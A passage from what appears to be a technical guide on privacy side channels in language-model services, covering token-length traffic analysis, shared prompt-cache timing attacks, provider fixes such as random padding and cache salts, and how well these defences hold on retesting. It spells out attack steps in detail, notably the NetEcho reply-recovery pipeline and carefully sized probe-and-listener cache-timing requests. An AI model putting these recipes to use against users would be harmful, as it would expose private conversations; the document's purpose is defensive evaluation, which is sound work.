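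Two competent teams can also review the same service and find different problems. Trail of Bits listed the tokenizer leak and NCC Group did not, even though NCC Group spent more time on its review and discussed cache leaks in general terms. So a clean report from one firm is only moderate evidence that a service has no serious side channels.

A bug bounty can run for years, cover new versions of the software, and attract specialists the provider wouldn't have thought to hire. However, participants choose what to work on, and they may prefer a flaw they can demonstrate in a day to a leak that takes a month of measurements and might not qualify for a reward. If a bounty receives no reports about side channels, outsiders can't tell how many people looked for them, if any did. A provider could help by publishing how many researchers used its tools and which parts they tested.

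Independent researchers can test what providers and manufacturers leave out. Chuang and colleagues attached a device to a server's memory, a type of attack that Intel and AMD consider out of scope. Gu and colleagues used one method to compare 17 providers. Independent researchers can also spend months measuring a leak that a hired reviewer only has time to mention. Their main disadvantage is that they often have to work from outside the service or on their own copy of it. They also tend to study systems they can access, so a proprietary service may receive less attention than an open-source engine.

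The hospital in the earlier example would learn very little from a provider's statement that "an independent firm has reviewed the service". It should ask for the full report and check whether the scope included its two observers, the person on the ward's Wi-Fi and the other customer of the model service. If the report mentions a leak, the hospital should ask whether anyone has measured it, on which version and under what load. If nobody has, it could ask the provider to allow that one test, which would probably cost much less than another general review.

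## How do findings become changes to the service?

When testers report a side channel, the provider's engineers try to reproduce it. They then rate how serious it is and decide whether to remove it, reduce it or accept it. If they change the service, they repeat the test and should keep a shorter version to run whenever the model, the serving engine or the streaming format changes.

### Reproducing and rating a finding

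A side channel is harder to reproduce than an ordinary software flaw, because the result is a rate of correct guesses that can vary with the model version, the load and the region. The testers should hand over their recordings and code along with the result. The engineers can run the code on the original recordings to check the analysis, then make new recordings to check whether the service still leaks. If the new recordings show no leak, the engineers should run a positive control before concluding that it is gone.

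A leak's rating depends on where the observer has to be, what resources the attack requires, how sensitive the leaked information is and how many people it affects. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, one in 10,000 is about a sensitive topic, and a detector finds 20% of those. An internet provider that carried all the traffic could correctly flag 200 conversations a day. Someone in a café who observes the traffic from 50 conversations a day would correctly flag one about every 1,000 days, on average. The engineers should therefore rate the leak separately for each observer.

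The rating also depends on what the provider has promised. A leak that only a rogue administrator can use is much more serious in a confidential-computing service than in an ordinary chatbot.

An attack can also become easier to carry out after the engineers have rated it. Microsoft published the *Whisper Leak* code and trained models, which saves work for both attackers and providers who want to test their own services.

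### Cloudflare's fix in 2024

Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length leak to Cloudflare through its public bug bounty. The leak affected Workers AI, which runs models for customers, and AI Gateway, which passes customers' requests to other companies' models. Cloudflare brought together systems engineers, security engineers and product managers, who had a call with the researchers. The researchers gave Cloudflare a notebook of runnable code so that it could try the attack itself.

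Cloudflare could have used the uneven results of its own tests as a reason to do nothing. It concluded instead that the risks were "not negligible" and chose the simplest remedy the researchers had suggested, random padding. Workers AI already sent each token in a small package of named fields, so the engineers added a field called "p" containing a string of random length. The messages in Cloudflare's published example begin like this:

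| Text, including any space before it | Characters of text | Characters of padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "portugal" | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| " is" | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| " a" | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| " southern" | 9 | 2 | 11 |

An eavesdropper now sees a longer message for "a" than for "southern". Customers didn't have to change anything, because their software could ignore the new field. Padding averages 19 characters per message across the whole example, and the field's name and punctuation add seven. An unpadded message would be about 98 bytes long, so the new field increases traffic by roughly a quarter.

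Cloudflare also made AI Gateway pad every streamed reply that passes through it, whichever company's model produced it. This helped customers whose model provider hadn't fixed the leak. But the padding starts at the gateway, so someone watching the connection between the model provider and Cloudflare may still see the original sizes. Cloudflare's account of the fix doesn't include a test of the padded service.

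### The response to Whisper Leak in 2025

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. They sent technical descriptions and gave demonstrations on request, then waited until November to publish. According to *Whisper Leak*, OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft rated the leak as moderate and was the last of the four to fix it, even though it employs both researchers.

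OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", which contains random text of variable length, and Microsoft later did the same for the models it hosts on Azure. Mistral added a field called "p", as Cloudflare had done earlier. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor the paper describes what xAI changed. Microsoft repeated the attack on Azure and judged that it was no longer a practical risk, although it still did much better than chance.

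Other providers declined to make changes or never replied, despite several reminders. McDonald and Bar Or don't name them or give their reasons. It's also unclear how many there were, because the paper gives 28 as the number of providers notified, which is also the number of models tested, but those models came from only 11 companies. Seven of these companies don't appear on the list of fixes: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Their absence doesn't show that any particular one refused. Alibaba, Anthropic and Google already sent tokens in groups, which gives some protection.

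OpenAI has kept its padding. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's current reference for one of its programming interfaces, still lists the option that controls it. *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page for OpenAI's Java library, explains that the padding is on by default and adds a small overhead. Developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. The application's users may have no way of knowing that the padding is off.

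The Java page also says the purpose is to "normalize payload sizes", which might suggest that OpenAI evens out the sizes instead of adding noise. A customer can check by adding the lengths of the text and the padding in each message and seeing whether the total stays the same. Microsoft's reference for Azure lists no switch for the padding, but Azure may still add it, which a customer can check by looking at a streamed reply.

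### Remedies for network traffic

Random padding hides the length of single tokens much better than the length of whole replies. Suppose each message carries one token and between 1 and 37 extra characters, with every number equally likely. The standard deviation of the padding in one message is √((37² − 1)/12) ≈ 10.7 characters, which is longer than most tokens. Over 300 messages, the large and small amounts partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 10.7 × √300 ≈ 185 characters. A 300-token reply contains about 1,350 characters, so an eavesdropper who subtracts the average padding can still estimate its length fairly well. They can also count the messages and time the gaps between them.

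Fixed-size padding makes every message the same length. That length has to fit the longest message, because any message that exceeded it would stand out. At 1,500 bytes, about the most an ordinary network packet carries, a 300-token reply would grow from 29 kilobytes to 450 kilobytes. At 128 bytes, it would grow by 30%, but the server might have to split long messages. Neither size hides the timing or number of messages.

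If the server groups tokens and sends five at a time, the eavesdropper sees one combined length instead of five. A group of 22 characters could divide into five tokens in 5,985 ways. Grouping also saves traffic, because five tokens share one wrapper. The text appears in small jumps, but at 50 tokens a second each group takes a tenth of a second to fill. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or suspect that providers group tokens to reduce network messages and screen updates, not to protect privacy. A provider with that motive could stop grouping when it redesigns its interface, without realising that this removes a protection.

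Injected packets are fake messages that the server mixes in with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or simulated fakes that arrived at random, about twice as often as real messages and with similar sizes. Some services send the whole reply so far in every message, so their fakes had to keep growing too. Injection doesn't delay real tokens, but it typically doubles or triples traffic, and the customer's software has to recognise and discard the fakes.

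Constant-rate release is a stricter method in which the server sends one fixed-size message at regular intervals, and sends an empty one if no text is ready. Suppose a model writes between 20 and 60 tokens a second, depending on the text. If the server always releases 20 a second, a 300-token reply takes 15 seconds even when the model could have finished in five. A faster rate would cause less delay but more empty messages. The duration of the stream still reveals the approximate length of the reply, unless the server also pads the end.

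With streaming turned off, an eavesdropper sees only one size and one delay per reply. OpenAI's developer guide, *Streaming API responses*, describes this as the default for its programming interface, so an application streams only if its developer asks for it. However, users see nothing until the whole reply is ready, which would take six seconds for a 300-token reply at 50 tokens a second. Turning streaming off also makes moderation easier, according to the guide, because the whole reply is available.

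Users have fewer options. Microsoft advises worried users to choose a provider that has fixed the leak, avoid very sensitive topics on untrusted networks, or use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another company's server. A VPN hides the chatbot's address from someone on the same Wi-Fi, but it doesn't necessarily change the pattern of sizes and gaps, and the VPN company can record that pattern itself.

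### Remedies for shared caches and queues

A cache salt prevents requests in different trust domains from matching. The application's server must set the salt, because an observer who could choose it might copy the victim's.

Smaller trust domains give more protection but make the cache less useful. If all the hospital's doctors share a salt, the service can process the 2,000-token system prompt once and reuse the result for everyone. If each doctor has a separate salt, a doctor who asks one question an hour gets no benefit from a cache that keeps text for 30 minutes. Each of those replies would start about 90 ms later on the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, because the provider would have to process the prompt again.

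Some cache settings don't separate users the way a salt does. OpenAI lets developers attach a "prompt cache key" to a request, but describes it as a way to get more cache matches, not as a barrier between users. For its newer models, OpenAI also lets developers choose where the cached part of a prompt ends. The hospital could use a setting like this to end the cached part after the system prompt, which should keep pasted patient records out of the cache. It would lose few matches, because doctors rarely send the same record twice.

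A provider can also keep a shared cache and delay the fast replies. In obormot's test, a match took 69 ms and a miss took 120 ms, so the server would hold the faster reply until 120 ms. This would still save computation, but users would no longer get faster replies. The right delay depends on the prompt's length and the server's load, and the provider would also have to hide the match in the usage fields. Even then, an observer might learn something from other requests, because those in the queue may move up when the server finishes early.

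A dedicated instance is a copy of the model that serves only one customer, so other customers don't share its cache or queue. If the customer is a hospital, the instance doesn't separate its doctors from one another or protect against someone monitoring the ward's Wi-Fi. The customer also pays for idle hardware, so one who keeps it busy 10% of the time still pays for the other 90%.

Rate limits slow attacks that need many guesses. Zheng and colleagues allowed their attack up to 25,000 requests in five minutes. At 60 requests a minute, that many requests would take almost seven hours, and the victim's text might have left the cache by then. A rate limit doesn't stop an observer who needs only one request to confirm a guess, and an observer who needs more might get around it by opening more accounts. Rate limits can also delay honest customers, such as a company that processes a day's documents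 in one batch.

| Remedy | What it hides or prevents | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Lengths of single tokens | More traffic | Provider; application builder, on its own connection to users |
| Fixed-size padding | All differences in message size | More traffic, sometimes much more | Provider; application builder, on its own connection to users |
| Grouping tokens | Separate sizes and gaps | Text appears in jumps | Provider; application builder, on its own connection to users |
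| Injected packets | Part of the size and timing pattern | Two to three times the traffic | Provider; application builder, if its software discards the fakes |
| Constant-rate release | Message sizes and gaps | Slower replies; empty messages | Provider; application builder, on its own connection to users |
| No streaming | The sequence of sizes and gaps | A wait for the whole reply | Application builder; user, if the application offers the choice |
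| Cache salt | Matches between trust domains | Repeated computation; slower replies | Provider; application builder that runs its own engine |
| Delayed release of cached replies | Time saved by a match | The cache's speed | Provider |
| Dedicated instance | Leaks to and from other customers | Idle hardware | Provider, for an application builder that pays |
| Burst limits | Attacks that need many requests | Delays for heavy users | Provider; application builder, for its own users |
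| VPN | Which service the user contacts, from a local observer | A fee; trust in the VPN company | User |

### Why speed usually wins

Caching and streaming leak information because they get text to the user sooner, which is also why customers like them. Customers can compare prices and waiting times before they choose a provider, but they can't see how often an eavesdropper would guess correctly. So if a provider slows its service to protect customers, they will notice the longer wait but not the protection.

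That probably helps explain why OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral all chose a random-length field. The field uses some bandwidth but hardly delays the reply, and McDonald and Bar Or argue that bandwidth usually constrains providers less than delay or computing power does. The conflict is only partial, since grouping tokens saves traffic, and Cloudflare presented its padding as a reason to use AI Gateway.

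Cache leaks are harder to fix because customers may want to see the matches. If a provider charges less for cached text, its customers will want to know how much of their text was cached. OpenAI includes this count in its replies. To hide matches completely, a provider would have to hide the count and the discount as well as the faster responses, so a provider that keeps the cache usually does better to restrict who shares it.

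### Should a provider ever accept a leak?

Accepting a small leak can be reasonable. A remedy raises prices or slows the service for every user, while few of them may ever face an observer able to exploit the leak. An attacker may also have easier options. For example, a provider whose website sends conversation titles to third-party trackers would probably protect more people by removing the trackers than by padding its messages. Google made a similar judgement about timing leaks in its relay when it relied on the number of users to hide each individual.

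A leak that looks harmless today may become harmful later, as better detectors extract more from stored recordings. Small leaks can also add up. If an observer has 16 suspects and gets four independent clues that each rule out half of those remaining, only one suspect is left. The people who decide whether to accept a leak usually aren't the ones it would harm, so they can easily underrate the risk.

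On balance, a provider should accept a leak only after measuring it, and only if the largest leak consistent with the data would do little harm. The absence of known attacks isn't enough reason to accept one. The provider should also assign someone to review the decision on a set date, or sooner if a better attack appears.

### Keeping the test

After changing the service, engineers should repeat the original test with a detector trained on the new traffic. The old detector might fail simply because the messages look different, and a real attacker would retrain.

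The full test is too slow to run at every release, but parts of it are quick. To check the padding, the engineers can stream a reply to themselves and calculate the correlation between the length of each piece of text and the size of its message. Without padding, the correlation is almost 1. Random padding lowers it, but not to zero. If token lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters and padding lengths have one of 10.7, the correlation is 2.5/√(2.5² + 10.7²) ≈ 0.23. An alarm that goes off above 0.5 would catch missing padding but stay silent when the padding works.

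The engineers can check the cache by sending a new long prompt from one test account and repeating it from another. If the usage fields show a cache hit for the second account, the engineers have found a problem without timing anything. They still need a timing test, because a service can share a cache without reporting it.

Frequent timing tests cause false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would fail about 18 times a year even if the service never leaked. If engineers act only when an immediate repeat also fails, they should expect about one false alarm a year, provided the two runs are independent. Requiring a second failure would also lower the chance of catching a real leak, for example from 95% to about 90%.

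The provider knows when it changes its model or engine, but customers often don't. OpenAI's replies have included a "system fingerprint" that customers could use to notice such changes, but OpenAI has deprecated it. Customers should therefore repeat their tests on a schedule. They should also check their own settings at each release, in case a developer has turned off padding to save bandwidth.

### The hospital's decision record

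Suppose the hospital finishes both of its tests. The observer on the ward's Wi-Fi can recognise some HIV conversations, but the other customer can't confirm the system prompt. The model service pads its messages, but the hospital's own server unpacks them and forwards the bare text to the ward. The hospital's record might look like this, with invented results:

| | (a) Diagnosis | (b) System prompt |
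|---|---|---|
| Result | Leak. The observer found 62 of the 200 HIV conversations, with four wrong alarms | No leak at the planned threshold. The observer answered "present" in 36 of 400 trials in World 1 and 32 of 400 in World 2 |
| Uncertainty | If the ward has 1,000 other conversations for each one about HIV, about 61% of alarms would be right | The advantage is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to +4.9 |
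| Controls | Both worked | Both worked; the hospital's own repeated prompts got faster replies |
| Rating | High: a patient's diagnosis, an observer who needs only a laptop and a login, and every doctor on the ward | Low, for the planned observer and decision rule |
| Decision | Reduce the leak by changing the hospital's server | Make no change; accept the remaining uncertainty |
| Until then | Turn streaming off; doctors wait about six seconds for a typical reply | Not applicable |
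| Not tested | The length of doctors' questions; the connection to the model service | Whether one doctor can detect another's text |
| Next test | Two weeks after the change, with new recordings and a retrained observer | Within a month, with two doctors' logins and an invented patient record |
| Review | In six months, or when the model, engine or streaming format changes | In six months, or when the provider changes its model, engine or cache rules |
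| Responsible | Head of the assistant's software team | Hospital security officer |

To reduce the diagnosis leak, the server will send a 512-byte message every half second, starting as soon as it receives the question. When the reply ends, the server will add empty messages until the total is a multiple of ten. A reply that takes six seconds would need 12 messages, so the server would send 20, or about 10 kilobytes. That is less than the 29 kilobytes of the original stream, because each message carries many tokens. Doctors would see each word up to half a second later. The observer could still tell how long a reply took to within five seconds.

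The testers made all their questions the same length, so the result doesn't show whether the length of a real question leaks information. The hospital could pad the questions in the browser at the same time, since a few hundred extra bytes are negligible.

Until the hospital has tested whether one doctor can detect another's text, it can limit caching to the system prompt, if the provider allows this. The testers should delete the trained HIV detector now, since they need only the scripts and the code to train a new one for the retest.

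## Do the fixes hold when they are tested again?

The fixes hold only partly when they are tested again. Random padding, token grouping and injected packets make traffic attacks less accurate, but the attacks still do far better than chance. In shared caches, defences that disguise a fast reply fail against an attacker who times other requests instead. Cache salts stop one trust domain from detecting another's text, but they also prevent the two domains from sharing a cache.

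### Three defences against Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or measured all three traffic defences in *Whisper Leak*. Their summary uses GPT-4o mini, which was very vulnerable to the attack and unusually resistant to the defences:

| Defence | How they tested it | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Live Azure traffic with padding on and off | 97.5% | 92.9% | More traffic; no figure given |
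| Groups of five tokens | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps; no figure given |
| Injected packets | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic; no added delay |

Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models in the simulation, and McDonald and Bar Or couldn't explain why GPT-4o mini benefited less. But some live services that already grouped tokens were still vulnerable. The attack scored 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, and 99% on two Qwen models from Alibaba, which sent about 4.4. Injecting packets also helped some models more than others. For a detector that used only packet sizes, it lowered the score from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash (81.0% before, 81.7% after).

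The padding result depends on having recorded padded and unpadded traffic in parallel. In the main experiment, the same type of detector had an AUPRC of 91.3% on this Azure model without padding, which is lower than its later score with padding. The two experiments may have used different shares of target conversations, which would change the AUPRC. Comparing the new padded recordings with the old unpadded ones would have made padding seem to worsen the leak slightly.

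A drop of about five points in an attack's score can matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack on GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% through OpenAI and 93.4% through Azure. At 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target conversation, the projected precision at 20% recall was 100% for OpenAI and 1.5% for Azure. But the test had about 2,340 ordinary questions, so that gap would come from about three false alarms for Azure and none for OpenAI. McDonald and Bar Or report no precision for padded traffic, so their results can't confirm Microsoft's view that padding removes the practical risk.

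### When padding covers only half the journey

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven common ways to deploy a language model and found full protection in only one, the official chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These chatbots grouped and padded their text, so an eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers attacked the other six types of deployment.

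Many applications, like the hospital's, undo their provider's protection by unpacking the text and streaming it to the user one token at a time. Common web frameworks don't add padding, so an eavesdropper near the user sees the token lengths that the provider tried to hide.

Grouping tokens without padding also leaks information. For example, each token from DeepSeek's programming interface came with about 264 bytes of wrapping. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens, because 3 × 264 = 792, and the remaining 12 bytes were the combined length of their text. An eavesdropper can still work out the number of tokens and their total length, but not the length of each one.

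Zhang, Wu and colleagues first trained a classifier to sort conversations into ten medical or ten legal topics, where random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They then tried to recover the text. In the last two columns, 1 means a perfect copy of the reply, measured by the edits needed to turn one text into the other:

| Arrangement | Protection | Topic accuracy: medical | Topic accuracy: legal | Recovered reply: medical | Recovered reply: legal |
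|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek's programming interface | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's programming interface | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | Grouping, but only as far as the application | 92.0% | 89.2% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Chatbot built on vLLM | Padding, but only as far as the application | 91.6% | 89.6% | 0.48 | 0.94 |
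| vLLM's programming interface | Several tokens per packet when guesses succeed | 87.4% | 85.6% | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The recovery tool, NetEcho, works in four steps:

1. The attacker uses the application as an ordinary customer and stores thousands of conversations with their traffic patterns.
2. When the victim's traffic arrives, a search model finds the stored conversations with the most similar patterns.
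3. A language model on the attacker's computer writes a likely reply, using those conversations as examples. The attacker's software allows only words that fit the lengths in the victim's traffic.
4. A second model guesses the victim's prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

The study's reported average success rate of 95% is hard to interpret. The study counted an attempt as successful if the recovered conversation was at least 50% similar to the original. The stored conversations from step 2 were already about 69% similar on average for the medical data and 52% for the legal data, using the mean of the study's three similarity measures. The attacker could therefore often pass the test before recovering any text.

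It is more informative to compare the attack with those stored conversations, which scored 0.32 for medical replies and 0.42 for legal ones on the edit measure. The attack on the GPT-4o chatbot raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.86, which is strong evidence that token lengths reveal much of a reply's wording. When the same model sent about two tokens per packet, the scores reached only 0.47 and 0.49. Sending tokens in pairs removed most of the attacker's gain, though topic accuracy remained high. The attack recovered prompts less exactly, raising the score for legal prompts from 0.31 to between 0.44 and 0.47.

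NetEcho assumes conditions that help the attacker, who knows which model the victim is using, has an account with the same application, and has a local model that splits text similarly. The stored conversations and the victim's also came from the same datasets, each covering only ten topics. A hospital assistant that uses standard forms might have similarly narrow conversations, but a general chatbot's are far more varied.

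The results for GPT-4o's API may also be out of date. Zhang, Wu and colleagues knew of no company except Cloudflare that claimed to pad its API responses, but OpenAI had added random padding in August 2025, two months before their paper appeared. They don't report testing grouping and padding together on the part of the network path that the eavesdropper can see.

### Why the detector has to be retrained

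An old detector can fail on padded traffic even when the traffic still leaks information. Suppose replies about HIV average 1,500 characters and other replies average 1,350, both with a standard deviation of 200. A detector that flags replies longer than 1,425 characters has an advantage of about 0.29.

The provider now adds an average of 19 characters to each of 300 messages, or 5,700 characters per reply. Every reply is far above the old threshold, so the detector flags them all and its advantage falls to zero. But an attacker who records some padded replies will move the threshold to 7,125. The random padding adds a standard deviation of about 185 characters to the total, which reduces the retrained detector's advantage to about 0.22, only a quarter less than before the padding.

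McDonald and Bar Or made a separate set of padded recordings, which suggests that they retrained their detector, although they don't say so explicitly. Engineers should also retrain the detector on different amounts of data. If its score is still rising with the largest training set, an attacker who collects more data will probably do better than the detector did in the test.

Sometimes the attacker has to change the method as well as the training data, as Sun and Xiao did to defeat attempts to hide cache matches.

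### Where the saved time goes

If the first person in a supermarket queue takes one minute less at the till than expected, each person behind them finishes a full minute sooner.

The same thing happens in a serving engine that takes requests in order and never idles while work is waiting. On a quiet vLLM server, a cache match of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68–69 ms sooner. An attacker can therefore send a probe containing the suspected text, followed by requests with fresh text that matches nothing in the cache, which Sun and Xiao call listeners. If the provider delays the probe's reply to make it look like a miss, the listeners still finish early.

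Careful sizing lets the attacker detect very short texts on a quiet server. The server in these tests read at most 2,048 tokens per step. To check for a 16-token text, the attacker could send four requests, 3 ms apart, and ask for one token of output from each:

1. A request with 4,096 fresh tokens keeps the engine busy for two steps while the others join the queue.
2. The probe contains the 16-token text and 1,000 fresh tokens.
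3. The first listener contains 1,048 fresh tokens.
4. The second listener contains 2,048 fresh tokens.

If the text is in the cache, the engine has 1,000 + 1,048 = 2,048 tokens to process for the probe and the first listener, which exactly fills one step. If it isn't, there are 2,064, and the listener's last 16 tokens wait for the next step. The attacker timed the gap between the first request's reply and the listener's reply, which was about 153 ms when the text was cached and 304–309 ms when it wasn't. With a single probe, the attacker's advantage was 0.985–0.989 for texts of 16 to 2,048 tokens.

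On a busy server, other customers' requests use part of each step, so the attacker needs more listeners, both before and after the probe. Listeners that finish in the same step get their replies together, so the attacker can see where each step ends. A miss shifts those endpoints. The attack used 20 requests to detect a 4,096-token text, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens.

The attacker sends all the requests in a short burst because another customer's request could spoil the reading. If other requests arrive randomly, at an average of λ per second, the chance that none arrives during a window of *w* seconds is *e*^(−λ*w*). With 2.27 requests a second and a window of 98 ms, that is about 80%. In the tests, an interruption seldom led to a wrong answer. Burst limits may not prevent the attack either. To block the 1,024-token version, a provider that enforced its limit every second would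 have to allow only about 50 requests a second, and an attacker could spread the requests over a few accounts.

### How well the attack worked

For the main test, Sun and Xiao ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU and replayed a 2023 record of Microsoft Azure traffic to stand in for other customers. At up to half the server's capacity, or about two to three requests a second, one probe had an advantage of 0.98 or more for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. In an earlier run, the advantage for 256-token texts was as low as 0.50 because replies from two steps sometimes merged. The researchers corrected the design, then repeated the corrected test with every setting fixed in advance, which makes the later result more convincing.

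They also tested an application that looks up documents to answer questions. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to identify which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. The passages came from Wikipedia, but knowing that someone needed a page about a particular illness could still reveal something private.

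The attack was weaker in other conditions:

| Condition | Length of text, in tokens | One-shot advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One server at 75% of capacity | Various | 0.66–0.98 |
| Attacker's requests 5 ms apart instead of in a burst | 1,024 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Four servers; the router looks for cached text | 1,024 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Four servers in turn; one probe | 1,024 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Four servers in turn; a probe to each | 1,024 | 0.34–0.41 |
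| Two servers with a budget of 8,192 tokens per step | 1,024 | 0.14–0.45 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at half capacity | 4,096 | 0.44 |

At high load, the attack failed mainly because the server had removed the victim's text from the cache to free memory. A provider that promises to keep cached text for a fixed time would lose this protection. Sending requests to servers in turn makes a single probe much less useful, but honest customers are also less likely to reach a server that has cached their text. With a larger step budget, the attacker needs a longer text to move a boundary noticeably.

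Sun and Xiao didn't test the attack on a commercial service, where its success would depend on unknown settings. They also didn't show that it can rebuild an unknown prompt on a busy server.

### Disguising the match

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying replies to cached prompts so that they look like cache misses. Nobody had published a working version, so Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect one, in which the attacker learns nothing from the probe's own reply. The listeners still had an advantage of 0.96–0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

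Random delays on every reply also affect the listeners, but they have to be very large. If each delay follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the attacker compares *k* listeners before the probe with *k* after it, then

advantage ≥ 2Φ(*s* / (2σ√(2/*k*))) − 1

Here *s* is the time shift that a match causes, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The formula leaves out the small variations in the engine's own speed. KVGov, a proposed defence, adds delays with a standard deviation of 20 ms, enough to hide a difference of a few milliseconds. But a carefully sized probe shifts the listener by a whole step of 156 ms. With one listener on each side, the advantage is still at least 0.994.

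On recordings from an idle server, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the shift to cut the attacker's advantage to 0.1. This would add an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each reply. Reading 1,024 tokens from scratch took only about 68 ms, so customers would lose more time than the cache saved them.

A retest that only repeats the original attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When the researchers added KVGov's delays to recordings from a busy server, the advantage of their original rule, which grouped replies by the gaps between them, fell to between 0.41 and 0.95. They then used the regular interval between steps to work out which step each reply came from, and the advantage on the same recordings was 0.987 or higher at up to half capacity.

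### Why a shared cache can't hide everything

When a customer's request runs faster because somebody else has sent the same text, the customer can notice the extra speed and infer that the text was in the cache. A fix that stops customers from learning whether others have sent a text must therefore also remove the speed they gain from other customers' requests.

Sun and Xiao prove a version of this that allows a little leakage. Suppose the best possible attack on one account's text has an advantage of at most ε, and *k* other accounts have sent the text. Replacing it with fresh text in one of those accounts can change what a customer sees by at most ε, measured by total variation distance. Replacing it in all *k* accounts, one after another, changes it by at most *k*ε. If waiting times can vary over a range of *R* seconds, then

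average time saved ≤ *R* × *k* × ε

For example, if no reply takes more than two seconds and one other account has sent the text, a customer can save at most 20 ms on average when ε is 0.01, and nothing when ε is 0.

The limit applies to customers who stay within the provider's rate limits, and the proof holds only under some conditions on how the victim behaves. The limit is also much looser for popular texts. If 1,000 accounts send the same public template and ε is 0.001, the formula allows the full two-second saving. The limit permits a system that shares very common texts while revealing little about any one account, but the proof doesn't show how to build one. One earlier idea is to share a text only after a secret number of accounts have sent it, but an attacker can defeat this by sending the text from enough accounts to reach the threshold.

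In principle, the provider could still benefit at zero leakage by skipping the repeated work and releasing every reply when it would have been ready without sharing. The GPU would sit idle in the meantime, which might save electricity but wouldn't make anyone's reply faster. The provider also can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it would have to add safety pauses, and these could eventually take more time than the match saved.

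A cache salt prevents the leak because text from one trust domain never matches cached text from another. The engine does the full work even if someone in another domain has already sent the same text, so response times don't reveal that they did. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, chosen by whoever knows where the boundaries are. Testers should also check every layer of the cache, since a shared store that ignores the salt would bring the leak back.

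Separate caches slow the server. When Yan and Zhang tested public prompts on a 14-billion-parameter model, giving each tenant a separate cache increased the median time to first token by 44–46%. In a heavier test with another model, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

### Do the defenders' claims conflict?

Researchers have proposed several defences that keep some of this speed. These researchers define leakage more narrowly than Sun and Xiao do, so a defence can meet its designers' goal and still fail Sun and Xiao's test.

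| Defence | What it does | What its designers assume the attacker observes | What remains detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheSolidarity | Allows the first match between tenants, then restricts later ones | Whether the attacker's own requests match | The first match (advantage 0.98) and the defence's own records (0.97–0.98) |
| SafeKV | Shares only text that a detector considers harmless | Time to first token | Any text that the detector allows tenants to share |
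| Mirage | Delays replies once a user has tried several guesses | Timing of the attacker's whole reply, and the order of replies | The first guess; probably the effect on other requests |
| A salt for each trust domain | Prevents matches between domains | Everything the attacker's accounts receive | Matches within a domain |

CacheSolidarity, a defence by Pennas and colleagues, marks a block of cached text after the first match by another tenant, then cuts later matches short. This makes it harder for an attacker to extend a guess step by step, but one match is enough to confirm a complete text. The marks also leak information, because a mark left by the victim's request changes how much of the attacker's next request matches. Sun and Xiao kept the protection on throughout their tests and corrected a bug in the published code, so a weak set-up doesn't explain their result.

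**Selective sharing.** SafeKV keeps new text private until a detector has checked it. Yan and Zhang found that this reduced one attack's success from 92.4% to 0.5% on their largest model. On their smallest, 2.0% of attempts still succeeded because the detector had misjudged some sensitive text. Sun and Xiao didn't run SafeKV, but they argue that even a perfect detector leaves shared text exposed, and that even when a public document is harmless, the fact that somebody retrieved it can be private.

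Yan and Zhang claim that Mirage is a provable defence. It keeps the cache shared and counts how many different continuations each user tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the first continuation gets a normal fast reply. If the user quickly tries another, Mirage delays the reply until about 97% of replies to ordinary cache misses would have started. It shifts the whole stream by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't reveal the delay.

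Mirage works well against attacks that need many guesses. On the 14-billion-parameter model, three attacks succeeded 92.4%, 59.4% and 68.8% of the time without a defence, and at most 0.4% of the time with Mirage. The researchers also tested it against an adaptive attacker who knew the design and trained new classifiers on the delayed replies. One classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers estimate from this score that each delayed guess reveals at most 0.06 bits.

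That estimate of the leak may be too low. In a later test, a classifier that used the gaps between tokens scored 0.63 on the largest model. The same calculation gives 0.26 bits, so an attacker might need about four guesses per bit instead of 17. Both estimates are rough because the calculation treats the classifier's score as an accuracy, and sampling noise can push the score above 0.5. Even so, a provider should use the strongest classifier's result when deciding whether the remaining leak is acceptable.

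The proof in Yan and Zhang covers only what the attacker can learn from the delayed replies themselves, and it relies on assumptions about how well Mirage imitates a miss. Sun and Xiao count everything the attacker's accounts receive, starting with the first probe, so the two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. But "provable" here doesn't mean that one customer can't tell whether another has sent a text.

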